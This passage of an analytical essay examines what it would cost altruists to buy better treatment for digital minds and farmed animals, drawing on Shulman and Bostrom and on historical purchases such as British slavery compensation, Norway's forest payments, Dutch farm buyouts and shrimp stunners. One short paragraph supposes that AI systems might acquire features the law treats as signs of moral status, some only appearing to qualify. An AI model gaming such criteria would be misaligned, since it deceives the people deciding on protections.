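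Growth alone doesn't make protection unaffordable, because *c* is a share. If humane treatment adds 1 percent to the cost of running one mind, it adds 1 percent to the cost of running a trillion. But protection could become unaffordable if altruists' wealth grows more slowly than everyone else's. Suppose altruists start with 1 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while everyone else owns the computers and doubles their wealth every year. After ten years, the altruists' share is about 0.0016 percent. They could avoid this by investing in computers early, so that their wealth grows with the population they want to protect.

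### When good treatment would be cheap

If a mind's welfare depends on its design, altruists may have to pay for a better design only once. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a way of training digital workers that doesn't distress them, and the new workers cost no more to run. The development cost is then $1 per worker for a billion workers, or a tenth of a cent per worker for a trillion.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to think such designs are possible. Boredom and tolerance wear away human pleasures because evolution shaped pleasure to spread genes, not to make anyone happy, but engineers could leave boredom and tolerance out. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal can benefit it nearly as much. A designer could motivate a mind with pleasures as strong as the worst pains,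 and might let it learn from mistakes through a drop in pleasure.

If welfare means getting what one wants, the task could be easier still. Designers could give a mind a wish that is trivial to satisfy, such as wanting somebody to press a particular red button at least once. But many people would doubt that such a mind had a good life, and an altruist who shared that doubt would have to pay for something better.

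### When it would be expensive

Suffering might help make digital workers useful. Suppose minds that feel something like pain learn faster from their mistakes, so that removing the pain makes them 5 percent less productive. If digital labour produces 90 percent of everyone else's income, *c* is 4.5 percent, and altruists would need about 4.3 percent of all resources even if sellers charged only their costs.

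Some kinds of protection also require extra hardware, no matter how well the minds are designed. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete outdated minds often and replace them with newer ones that earn more. If dying young is bad for a mind that could have lived much longer, protecting it means keeping it running. An owner who replaces his one worker every month needs enough hardware for one mind. If he promises each worker ten years and still creates a new one every month, he eventually needs enough for 120. He could save money by running the retired minds slowly, but that might be unfair to them.

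A different problem arises if nobody can tell which systems have welfare. Caviola's co-author thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI systems could matter morally, and argues that people should give a system some consideration even when the evidence leaves the question open. That advice is reasonable, but following it is expensive for a buyer. If only 1 in every 100 systems can suffer and she can't tell which, she has to pay to protect all 100, so protecting each mind that can suffer costs her 100 times the price of protecting one system.

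Protection could also increase the number of systems that seem to qualify for it. The same essay suggests that AI systems that would gain from legal protection would have a reason to acquire whatever features the law treated as signs of moral status. Some might come to matter morally as a result, while others would only appear to.

### A best case from space

Shulman's estimate suggests how small the sacrifice could be in the most favourable conditions. He imagined two civilisations that start settling the universe at about the same time. One wants only to expand as fast as it can. The other wants to fill the star systems it reaches with people living rich, happy lives. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each stop.

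The second civilisation can expand almost as fast as the first and turn to creating welfare only when little territory is left to win. Until then, its probes just have to carry an instruction to create welfare later. The instruction might add a billionth to the data on board, and data is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman thought it might slow the journey by only a trillionth. When the first civilisation's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the second's would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

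Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation that expands a trillionth more slowly reaches about three trillionths less space. If that loss were the whole cost of protection, altruists with a millionth of all resources could pay sellers 300,000 times that cost.

However, this estimate covers only the cost of giving the probes the instruction. Creating the happy lives once the probes arrive will take matter and energy, and a power holder with other plans for that galaxy will want payment for their use. The estimate also leaves out how a civilisation treats the minds that work for it during the expansion. Shulman expected fuel, shielding and machinery to leave little room for computing on the probes, but billions of digital workers might design and launch them from home. An altruist who paid for the instruction would also have to trust that the probes would still obey it billions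 of years later.

### Payments that never end

An altruist who pays for better treatment may have to pay only once, or for as long as the beings exist. Godfroy and colleagues found that this depends on the animal. Calves can live in groups with almost no lasting effect on costs. Sows that give birth outside crates can be as productive as before if the farmer invests in well-designed pens. For hens, the running costs stay permanently higher.

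A farmer who has rebuilt his pig barn without crates has little reason to put them back, so altruists could pay for the building work once and then stop. A single payment wouldn't be enough for an egg farmer. IEEP's *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector* points out that farmers switching to cage-free eggs face continuing costs as well as the initial investment. To cover $21 billion a year forever, altruists would need a fund of about $420 billion that earned 5 percent a year after inflation. They might get more for their money from reforms where the main obstacle is the initial investment.

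The fund would have to be larger if the number of animals kept rising. At 1.85 percent a year, the recent growth rate in the number of land animals killed, the bill would double in about 38 years, and the altruists would need about $670 billion at the start. In general, the fund has to equal the first year's bill divided by the gap between its rate of return and the growth rate of the population. If the population grows faster than the fund, no sum is large enough. Fishcount estimates that the number of farmed fish killed each year rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019, or nearly 8 percent a year. A fund that earned 5 percent could not have kept up with that growth, and it would fall further behind if it had to protect digital minds that doubled in number every year.

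The payments could also lead to the creation of new beings, even if no owner meant to exploit the payments. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push digital minds' wages down towards the bare cost of running them. Any extra money paid per mind would then make it possible to run more minds, and they warn that claims on the payments would become "effectively insatiable". An altruist could limit her risk by paying for a fixed amount of hardware, however many minds the owner ran on it.

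### Harm that moves elsewhere

If protection makes one farm's eggs more expensive, customers can buy from another farm or another country. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Transition Has Consequences* describes a study in which United Egg Producers, an American industry group, predicted that a complete move to cage-free eggs would raise prices by at least 25 percent and increase imports. The group had an interest in making the change look expensive. The European Commission takes the risk seriously enough that its draft reportedly includes similar welfare rules for imported poultry products.

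A payment that covers a farmer's whole extra cost should shift less harm elsewhere than a ban does. He can sell his eggs at the old price, so his customers have no reason to switch to another producer. The same would be true of a company that ran its digital workers humanely at an altruist's expense, unless the humane workers were slower and its customers cared about speed.

Payments to produce or eat less are more likely to move harm elsewhere. Suppose altruists pay people to give up 100,000 chickens a year. The price of chicken falls slightly, other people buy 40,000 more, and farmers raise only 60,000 fewer. The altruists have to divide their spending by 60,000 instead of 100,000, so each chicken spared costs them two thirds more. If other people bought all 100,000, the payments would spare no chickens.

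### The cost of checking

Somebody also has to make sure that sellers keep their promises. The Open Wing Alliance, a network of campaign groups, publishes yearly reports on whether companies are keeping their cage-free pledges, as The Humane League's *Global Campaigns* explains. The alliance's 2025 report found that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, according to PoultryMed's *OWA cage-free egg fulfillment report 2025* (2025). These companies expect campaigners to criticise them in public if they fail, so a seller who had only taken an altruist's money might be less reliable.

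The cost of inspection per animal depends on how many animals an inspector can check in one visit. Two visits a year at $1,000 each would cost 2 cents a hen on a farm with 100,000 hens, but $4 a hen on a farm with 500, which is more than the better housing itself would cost. In 2021 the United States had only 627 egg farms with 50,000 hens or more, so inspecting all of them twice a year would cost about $1.25 million. Small farms and fishponds across Asia would be much harder to cover.

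Inspectors might visit data centres too rarely to be of much use. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than human brains. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would live through a thousand years between yearly inspections. Checks would have to be automatic and almost continuous, and altruists would have to pay for the computers that ran them.

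### Preventing the worst or securing the best

How much altruists have to buy also depends on what they count as protection. *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage-free aviaries?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores a year of a hen's life so that 1 is a fully healthy life and anything below zero contains more suffering than happiness. Its author estimates these scores:

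| Housing | Score for a year of life |
|---|---|
| Bare cage | −1.79 |
| Furnished cage, with extras such as perches | −1.09 |
| Cage-free barn | −0.80 |
| Fully healthy life | 1.00 |

On these estimates, a furnished cage gives a hen about 70 percent of the improvement that a barn does. But even a barn closes only a little over a third of the gap between a bare cage and a fully healthy life, and a hen's life there still contains more suffering than happiness. The $21 billion would therefore relieve some of the worst conditions but fall far short of giving hens good lives. The scores are one person's judgements, and they could change a lot if he weighed different pains slightly differently.

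One objection raised in reply to *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage-free aviaries?* is that the cheaper reform could hinder a better one. Barns in Europe have improved as farmers gained experience, but furnished cages leave little room for improvement. An altruist who paid for millions of furnished cages might find that farmers wanted to use them for decades before considering anything else.

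The gap between the two aims could be much wider for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without creating any minds with superhumanly bad lives, and that any compromise should include measures against such lives, even if humans lose something by them. Few power holders would lose much by agreeing to this, so *c* would be small, except where a hostile holder wants the suffering itself. But if altruists wanted everyone else to devote half of their resources to minds with the best possible lives, *c* would be 50 percent, and the altruists would need a third of all resources even if sellers charged only their costs.

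Altruists who want good lives to exist can also pay whoever can create them most cheaply. Caviola's co-author suggests that AI systems with no concern for other minds might create minds that matter morally because others would pay them to.

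## What past purchases of protection achieved

Past deals give some evidence of whether power holders would accept payment for protection and then keep their word, which cost estimates can't show. Governments made most of the large deals, and they usually paid to protect forests, reduce pollution or end slavery, not to improve the treatment of animals.

### Compensation for British slave owners

In August 1833 the British Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. It covered more than 800,000 enslaved people and paid their owners £20 million. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett 2022) describes the money as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The payment equalled about 40 percent of the government's total spending in 1833, which was £48.8 million according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government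 loan*. The state borrowed the money and, according to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, finished repaying the resulting debt in 2015.

Researchers at University College London traced awards to 46,000 owners, according to a summary of their work for REF 2021, a national assessment of university research. The £20 million came to about £25 for each enslaved person. Officials had valued these people at about £45 million, so the money covered less than half of the owners' supposed loss.

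Unpaid labour by the enslaved made up part of the rest. When the act took effect in August 1834, it freed only children under six outright. In most colonies everyone older became an "apprentice", who had to keep working for the former owner without wages for up to 45 hours a week. Field workers had to serve six years and others four. Protests in the colonies and a new campaign in Britain ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early for the field workers. The former slaves received no compensation, which the Tax Justice Network (2020) connects to inequality in Britain today. Parliament and the owners had agreed on terms that suited them both, and the enslaved had no say in them.

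The protection lasted, since slavery never became legal again in these colonies. But some of the harm moved elsewhere. After 1846 Britain lowered its duties on foreign sugar, much of which came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil, and planters in the British Caribbean replaced some of their workers with indentured labourers from India.

Britain's abolition of slavery was a compulsory purchase, not a voluntary one by a minority, although people often cite it first when they argue that money can end an atrocity. Slave owners could lobby for a higher price but could not hold out for one by refusing to sell. Taxpayers paid whether or not they cared about slavery. Parliament acted only after decades of campaigning and a huge slave uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832. The £20 million in compensation made it easier to pass a law compelling owners to sell, but the law was still needed.

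### Forests, and oil left in the ground

Norway's forest agreements are closer to the deals that altruists would make in a multipolar world, because both parties are independent states and either can withdraw. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million over about five years if it kept deforestation low. The timing was bad because the price of gold had risen sharply and miners were clearing forest across the region.

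Roopsind and colleagues estimated the effect of the payments by comparing Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana" built from data on comparable countries that had no such deal. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019) reports that from 2010 to 2015 deforestation held roughly steady in the real Guyana and rose by 30 percent in the synthetic one, a difference of 12.8 million tons of emissions. After the payments ended, tree cover loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it was higher than in the synthetic Guyana. Roopsind suspects that the end of the payments was one cause but isn't certain, and Guyana disputes that clearing jumped at all.

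Clearing also rose across the border in Suriname while the deal was running, according to The Local. If miners moved there from Guyana, the agreement saved less forest than it seemed to. The estimate would also overstate the deal's effect, because Suriname was one of the countries used to represent Guyana without a deal, and the miners' move would have raised clearing there while lowering it in Guyana.

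In 2010, Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing emissions from deforestation, and the next year Indonesia stopped issuing new permits to clear certain forests. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) estimate that by 2018 the halt had prevented between 67.8 and 86.9 million tons of emissions from forests on dry land, worth $339 million to $434.5 million at the agreed price of $5 a ton. They found no effect on peat forests, which hold far more carbon. Indonesia ended the partnership in 2021 after a dispute about when Norway would pay.

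Payments can do lasting good even if sellers return to their old habits. *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ initiative (Pará, Brazil)* followed 113 households, 52 of which had joined a project that paid smallholders and helped them earn a living without clearing land. Each participating household kept, on average, an extra 7.8 to 10.3 percent of its forest cover. Clearing picked up again after the project ended, but the households did not cut down the forest they had saved. Suppose a farmer clears two hectares a year, stops for five years while someone pays him, and then resumes at the old rate. Until the forest runs out, he will have cleared ten hectares less than he would have without the payments. Similarly, if an egg farmer puts cages back when the payments stop, the hens that lived without them have still had better lives, though the next flock does not benefit.

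Ecuador tried to sell protection but found almost no buyers. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under one part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid about $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from it. That was about $5 a barrel for some 700 million barrels. The park is home to 610 species of birds and 204 of mammals, and two Indigenous groups live there in voluntary isolation.

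Germany's parliament promised $50 million a year, but in 2010 the development minister, Dirk Niebel, cancelled the contribution, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *Yasuni's oil future*. When Correa gave up in 2013, the fund had received only about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target. Each rich country would benefit from the unburned oil whoever paid for it, so free-riding must be part of the explanation for the shortfall. In an article carried by Films For Action (2024), the writer also recalls delegates from rich countries saying privately at the 2010 climate talks that the sum did not bother them, but that they were afraid of what other countries would demand for leaving their own oil alone.

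Ecuador wanted the oil money for its own sake and would have drilled even if nobody had cared about the park, so its offer was not a threat. The delegates worried that some later sellers might have no serious plans to drill. A buyer known to pay has to work out which plans are real, and these buyers preferred not to start paying.

In August 2023, 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to end drilling in the area, without the payment Correa had sought for leaving the oil in the ground. ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* (2024) reports that the constitutional court gave the government a year to close the wells, and the government asked for at least five years and five months more. By August 2025 it had shut 10 of the 247 wells, according to CuencaHighLife's *Two years after voters ordered an end to Yasuní oil production* (2025), and Human Rights Watch's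 *Ecuador officials ignore rainforest protection referendum* (2025) urged it to speed up. The vote changed the law but not the oil's value to the state, which a payment might have helped offset.

### Closing Dutch livestock farms

The Dutch government has spent more on paying farmers to stop keeping animals than any charity could, though its aim was to reduce pollution. Ammonia from livestock barns damages nature reserves by overloading them with nitrogen. Between 2019 and 2025 the government offered farmers €4.2 billion to close. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Livestock housing emissions decreased by 18%, half due to farm closure schemes* (2026) found that 1,329 farmers had accepted and that 38 percent of the money was left over. That puts the amount for those farmers at about €2.6 billion, or nearly €2 million each.

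The schemes are designed to make farm closures last. Irish Farmers Journal's *Holland gets €1.5bn farm buy-out schemes approved by Commission* explains that farmers can be compensated for up to their full losses, that closure must be irreversible, and that later buyers may not breed livestock on the site. The government doesn't have to keep paying for a closure, whereas an altruist would have to keep paying for cage-free hens. The government can also check that a farm is still closed by looking at it.

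Dutch pig numbers fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2025, chickens by 14 percent and cattle by 7 percent, according to Agriland's *Dutch farmers offered €4.2bn since 2019 in 'termination' schemes*. The buyouts caused only part of this. The Court of Audit attributes half of the 18 percent fall in barn emissions to them. Statistics Netherlands reports in *Pig population falls below 10 million for the first time* that the number of pig farms has nearly halved since 2015, while the number of pigs per farm has risen by nearly 50 percent. None of the buyout money was for treating the remaining pigs better. The auditors counted emissions inside the Netherlands, so their figures don't show how many extra pigs farmers in other countries raised to fill the gap.

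The unspent money shows the limits of a voluntary offer. Eight percent of pig farmers took part but only 2 percent of cattle farmers, even though cattle produce more than half of barn emissions. Some farmers may be waiting for a better price, and others may be unwilling to quit farming at any price the government would consider. The government still seems to think buyouts are worthwhile. In July 2026 the European Commission approved a further €715 million for them, according to the farming site 3tres3 (2026).

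### The whales nobody bought

In 2012 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and Leah Gerber proposed in *Nature* that opponents of whaling should be able to pay to save whales. The International Whaling Commission had banned commercial whaling since 1986, but Japan, Norway and Iceland kept hunting whales through exemptions from the ban and objections to it. Under the proposal, the commission would give its members a sustainable number of "whale shares". The holder of a share could use it to kill a whale, leave it unused for a year, retire it permanently, or sell it to anyone, including a conservation group.

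Buying whales' protection looked affordable. ASU News' *Can we save whales by putting a price on their heads?* conservatively estimates that anti-whaling groups spent $25 million a year, at a time when the yearly catch had doubled to about 2,000. The proposal to put a price on whales suggested $13,000 for a minke whale and $85,000 for a fin whale. Whalers were killing about 1,590 whales a year, excluding hunting by Indigenous communities. If all of them had been minkes, conservationists could have bought every one for just under $21 million.

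Campaigners strongly opposed the idea. *Putting a Price Tag on Whales Won't Save Them* (2012), from the American environmental group NRDC, argues that the idea would legalise commercial whaling and reward three countries for defying or evading the ban, while countries that had obeyed it, such as South Korea, might get less. It describes whaling as a dying industry with warehouses full of meat that few people want, and credits the ban with saving hundreds of thousands of whales.

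Under the ban, most countries regard whaling as illegitimate, so in principle nobody owes whalers anything for stopping. Whale shares would have given whalers a recognised right to kill whales, and conservationists would then have had to pay them not to use it. That is a good trade only if the ban is failing and will keep failing, which the two sides disputed.

Smith, Asche and colleagues, in *Will a catch share for whales improve social welfare?*, add practical objections, including free-riding, since everyone who loves whales benefits when somebody else retires a share. They cite a survey-based estimate that American households would be willing to pay around $10 billion a year to conserve one other marine mammal, the Steller sea lion. Anti-whaling groups spend $25 million, which suggests that donations capture a tiny part of what people say such animals are worth to them, though survey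 respondents did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

Legal trade could also give more people a taste for whale meat, as happened with bluefin tuna after sushi became popular in the United States. More countries may also seek a share of a valuable quota. The Atlantic tuna commission had between 10 and 20 members for 25 years, but after it adopted national quotas in the mid-1990s, its membership grew to 48 by 2010. Smith and colleagues expect a similar rush to join the whaling commission, which is open to any state.

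*Buying Whales to Save Them*, an essay by Gerber and the ethicist Ben Minteer, responds to people who find it offensive to put a price on whales. It argues that a price is only a tool and doesn't claim to measure what a whale is worth. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that markets crowd out moral attitudes, but the essay says he overlooked markets in which the buyer's aim is to leave the animal alone. No such market for whales ever opened. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, so a share system run by the commission would have lost one of its main sellers.

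### Selling welfare separately from food

Shoppers who want to improve hens' lives can do so only by buying eggs, which excludes vegans. In 2011 the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk proposed selling animal welfare separately from food. Inspectors would score the welfare of animals on each farm, and the farmer would receive "animal well-being units" to sell in a separate market, where anyone could buy them, including people who don't eat eggs.

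Suppose a farm earns one unit per hen for each point on the welfare scale. With 1,000 hens at 5 points, it has 5,000 units to sell, and better housing that raises the score to 8 would give it 8,000. The farmer could also reach 8,000 by keeping 1,600 hens in the old housing, so selling units might encourage farmers to keep more animals. Lusk expected only a slight increase, because a farmer with more hens still has to find buyers for the eggs. He also expected production to shift towards farms with higher scores.

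A commenter on *Creating market incentives or shrimp stunning credits*, a proposal for a similar market, shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose a kilogram of shrimp ordinarily costs $10.00 to produce, and $10.10 if the producer stuns the shrimp before slaughter. A credit worth slightly more than 10 cents makes stunning profitable, but a producer who raised shrimp that no one will eat, just to collect the credit, would lose almost $10 a kilogram. This protection against fraud depends on the credit's low price, so a buyer who cared intensely and bid the price up would weaken it. In the comments on *The current market price for animal welfare is zero*, a 2025 memo from the same charity, a reader imagines a donor so generous that farmers keep hens only to collect the money and throw the eggs away.

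The nearest thing to Lusk's market today is the trade in cage-free egg credits run by Global Food Partners, a consultancy in Singapore. Sentient's *Can Egg Credits Crack Asia's Cage-Free Bottleneck?* explains how it works. A farmer who can't find a buyer for cage-free eggs sells them as ordinary eggs at a lower price and receives credits for them. A hotel or restaurant company that can't get enough cage-free eggs buys ordinary ones and covers the shortfall with the farmer's credits. Only the original farmer may sell a credit, and only to a buyer in the same jurisdiction, so that middlemen can't profit from price differences.

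Purchases of credits have been small. In April 2026, Global Food Partners (2026) announced that the caterer Compass Group had bought about 4,000 credits in India, each covering 1,000 eggs, with the money going to three farms. Roughly 20,000 average hens lay four million eggs in a year, while the United States alone had about 149 million cage-free hens in July 2026 (USDA 2026). Buyers and farmers negotiate prices privately. If Indian farmers' extra costs matched the 19 cents a dozen that campaigners estimate for cage-free eggs, a credit would have to sell for about $16 to cover them, and Compass Group's whole purchase would have come to about $63,000.

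The buyers are companies that promised to go cage-free, mostly under pressure from campaigners, and need a way to keep the promise, so they are not altruists in the sense that matters here. aviNews' *Food industry leaders adopt cage-free credits to achieve their cage-free commitments* (2025) lists Kellanova, Best Western and PizzaExpress among them. It says credits let companies report that they have met their pledges in full, but Compassion in World Farming's *Cage-free Credits for Laying Hens* (2024) says companies must not report this. The charity accepts credits only where cage-free eggs are scarce, and for three years at most. Global Food Partners also wants the scheme to lead to a point where credits are no longer needed.

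The best example of altruists buying protection for animals directly is the Shrimp Welfare Project, a British charity that gives shrimp producers free electrical stunners to knock shrimp out before slaughter. Producers otherwise leave shrimp to suffocate in air or put them in icy slurry, and dying can take many minutes and sometimes hours. In return, a producer has to stun at least 100 million shrimp a year and have a buyer for them. The charity's *Major milestone for humane slaughter* (2025) reports that by September 2025 it had 21 agreements covering an estimated 4 billion shrimp a year. SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements* reports that the charity has since signed its thirtieth.

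The organisation that achieved this had revenue of $2.9 million in 2024, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025). Four billion shrimp is still less than 1 percent of the number that farms kill each year, and stunning improves only the end of a shrimp's life.

The deal is cheap because the producers give up so little. The stunner is a one-time purchase, and the producer may even gain from it. The head of Seajoy, a large Central American producer, told SeafoodSource that stunned shrimp had better texture, fewer defects and a longer shelf life. That raises Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, because a company that profits from stunning might eventually have bought the machine itself. But many producers apparently wouldn't have. The charity says they often turn down even a free stunner because customers aren't asking for it, and that most who accept one stun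 only the minimum.

### Which purchases worked

| Purchase | Who paid | Could the sellers refuse? | Did the protection outlast the payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition | Their own government | No | Yes |
| Guyana's forests | A foreign government | Yes | Probably not, though Guyana disputes this |
| Brazilian smallholders' forests | An aid project | Yes | The saved trees stood, but clearing resumed |
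| Dutch livestock farms | Their own government | Yes | Yes, the farms can't reopen |
| Cage-free credits | Food companies | Yes | Too early to say |
| Shrimp stunners | A charity | Yes | Too early to say |

Protection lasted longest when the money paid for a change that was hard to reverse, such as a new legal status or a permanent ban on livestock at a site. When the seller could return to the old practice at any time, protection lasted about as long as the payments did. Stunners fall somewhere in between, because a producer who owns one could stop using it but has little reason to.

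States paid for nearly all the large purchases of protection. They can tax people who care only a little, which overcomes free-riding, and within their borders they can bind future owners to a closure. The only large purchase in which private donors paid holders directly was slave redemption in Sudan, where fraud makes it impossible to know how much protection the donors bought. So there is no past case in which a small minority bought decent treatment for most of the beings in an industry.

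### Why people so rarely buy protection for animals

Lusk blamed the lack of a market. Advocates would like to buy higher welfare and farmers could supply it, but nobody had defined a unit of welfare, measured it or put it on sale. This explains why ordinary shoppers don't buy welfare, but it is less convincing for charities with millions to spend. The Shrimp Welfare Project needed only a manufacturer and a contract. Egg credits have had a working market for about six years, but it has attracted few buyers who weren't already under pressure.

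Distaste clearly mattered for whales, since the groups that would have had to buy protection found even a cheap purchase unacceptable. It has mattered less for hens, as three groups that campaign against cages, The Humane League, Animal Equality and Mercy For Animals, have endorsed egg credits. The difference may be that caging hens is legal in most of Asia, so paying a farmer to stop doesn't give up anything advocates had already won. Some people also object to offsetting itself. Another reader of the charity's memo objected that a better life for one hen does nothing for the hen that is in pain, whereas carbon absorbed in one place can cancel carbon emitted in another.

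The best explanation for why organised groups have bought little protection is that campaigning has been cheaper. Smith and colleagues note that American environmentalists could buy and retire permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but bought few because they had already lobbied successfully for a strict limit on total emissions. Advocates for hens are in a similar position, since campaigning costs far less per hen than paying farmers. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that one multinational's pledge can change the practices of many suppliers, and The Humane League's *2026 Eggsposé* (2026) counts ten American states with cage-free laws. The stunner programme suggests that paying and campaigning can help each other. All 11 major British supermarkets have made pledges on shrimp welfare, which gives producers a reason to want stunners, and providing the machines free makes the pledges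 easier to keep.

Free-riding explains why the many people who care a little don't pay for protection that campaigns can't secure. It also explains why governments are the main buyers of forests.

### How far the cases apply to advanced AI

British abolition and the Dutch buyouts depended on a government with authority over the sellers. Independent power holders would have no one above them, so Norway's agreements are a better guide. They show that a buyer can change a foreign state's behavior for several years at a moderate price, but also that both sides can then let the arrangement lapse. If AI makes it possible to write contracts that neither party can break, such arrangements might last longer.

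Campaigning could lose its advantage over buying protection, because campaigners can't pressure an owner of digital workers who needs neither customers nor votes. Altruists might then buy protection far more often than they do today.

Better measurement would help only with some kinds of protection. The Shrimp Welfare Project hopes that sensors on stunners will automatically record each kilogram of shrimp stunned, and a commenter suggested checking that the animals were moving before stunning and had stopped afterwards. Even that test can't fully prove that a shrimp is unconscious, and nobody has an equivalent test for digital minds.

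Future altruists might be vastly richer than any of these buyers. One percent of today's world income would give them about $1.1 trillion a year, more than four thousand times what Norway promised Guyana in total. So failures caused by a lack of money are poor evidence of what they could achieve. But rich countries could easily have afforded the $3.6 billion Ecuador wanted. According to the account of the 2010 talks, they held back because they expected the next seller to ask for more.
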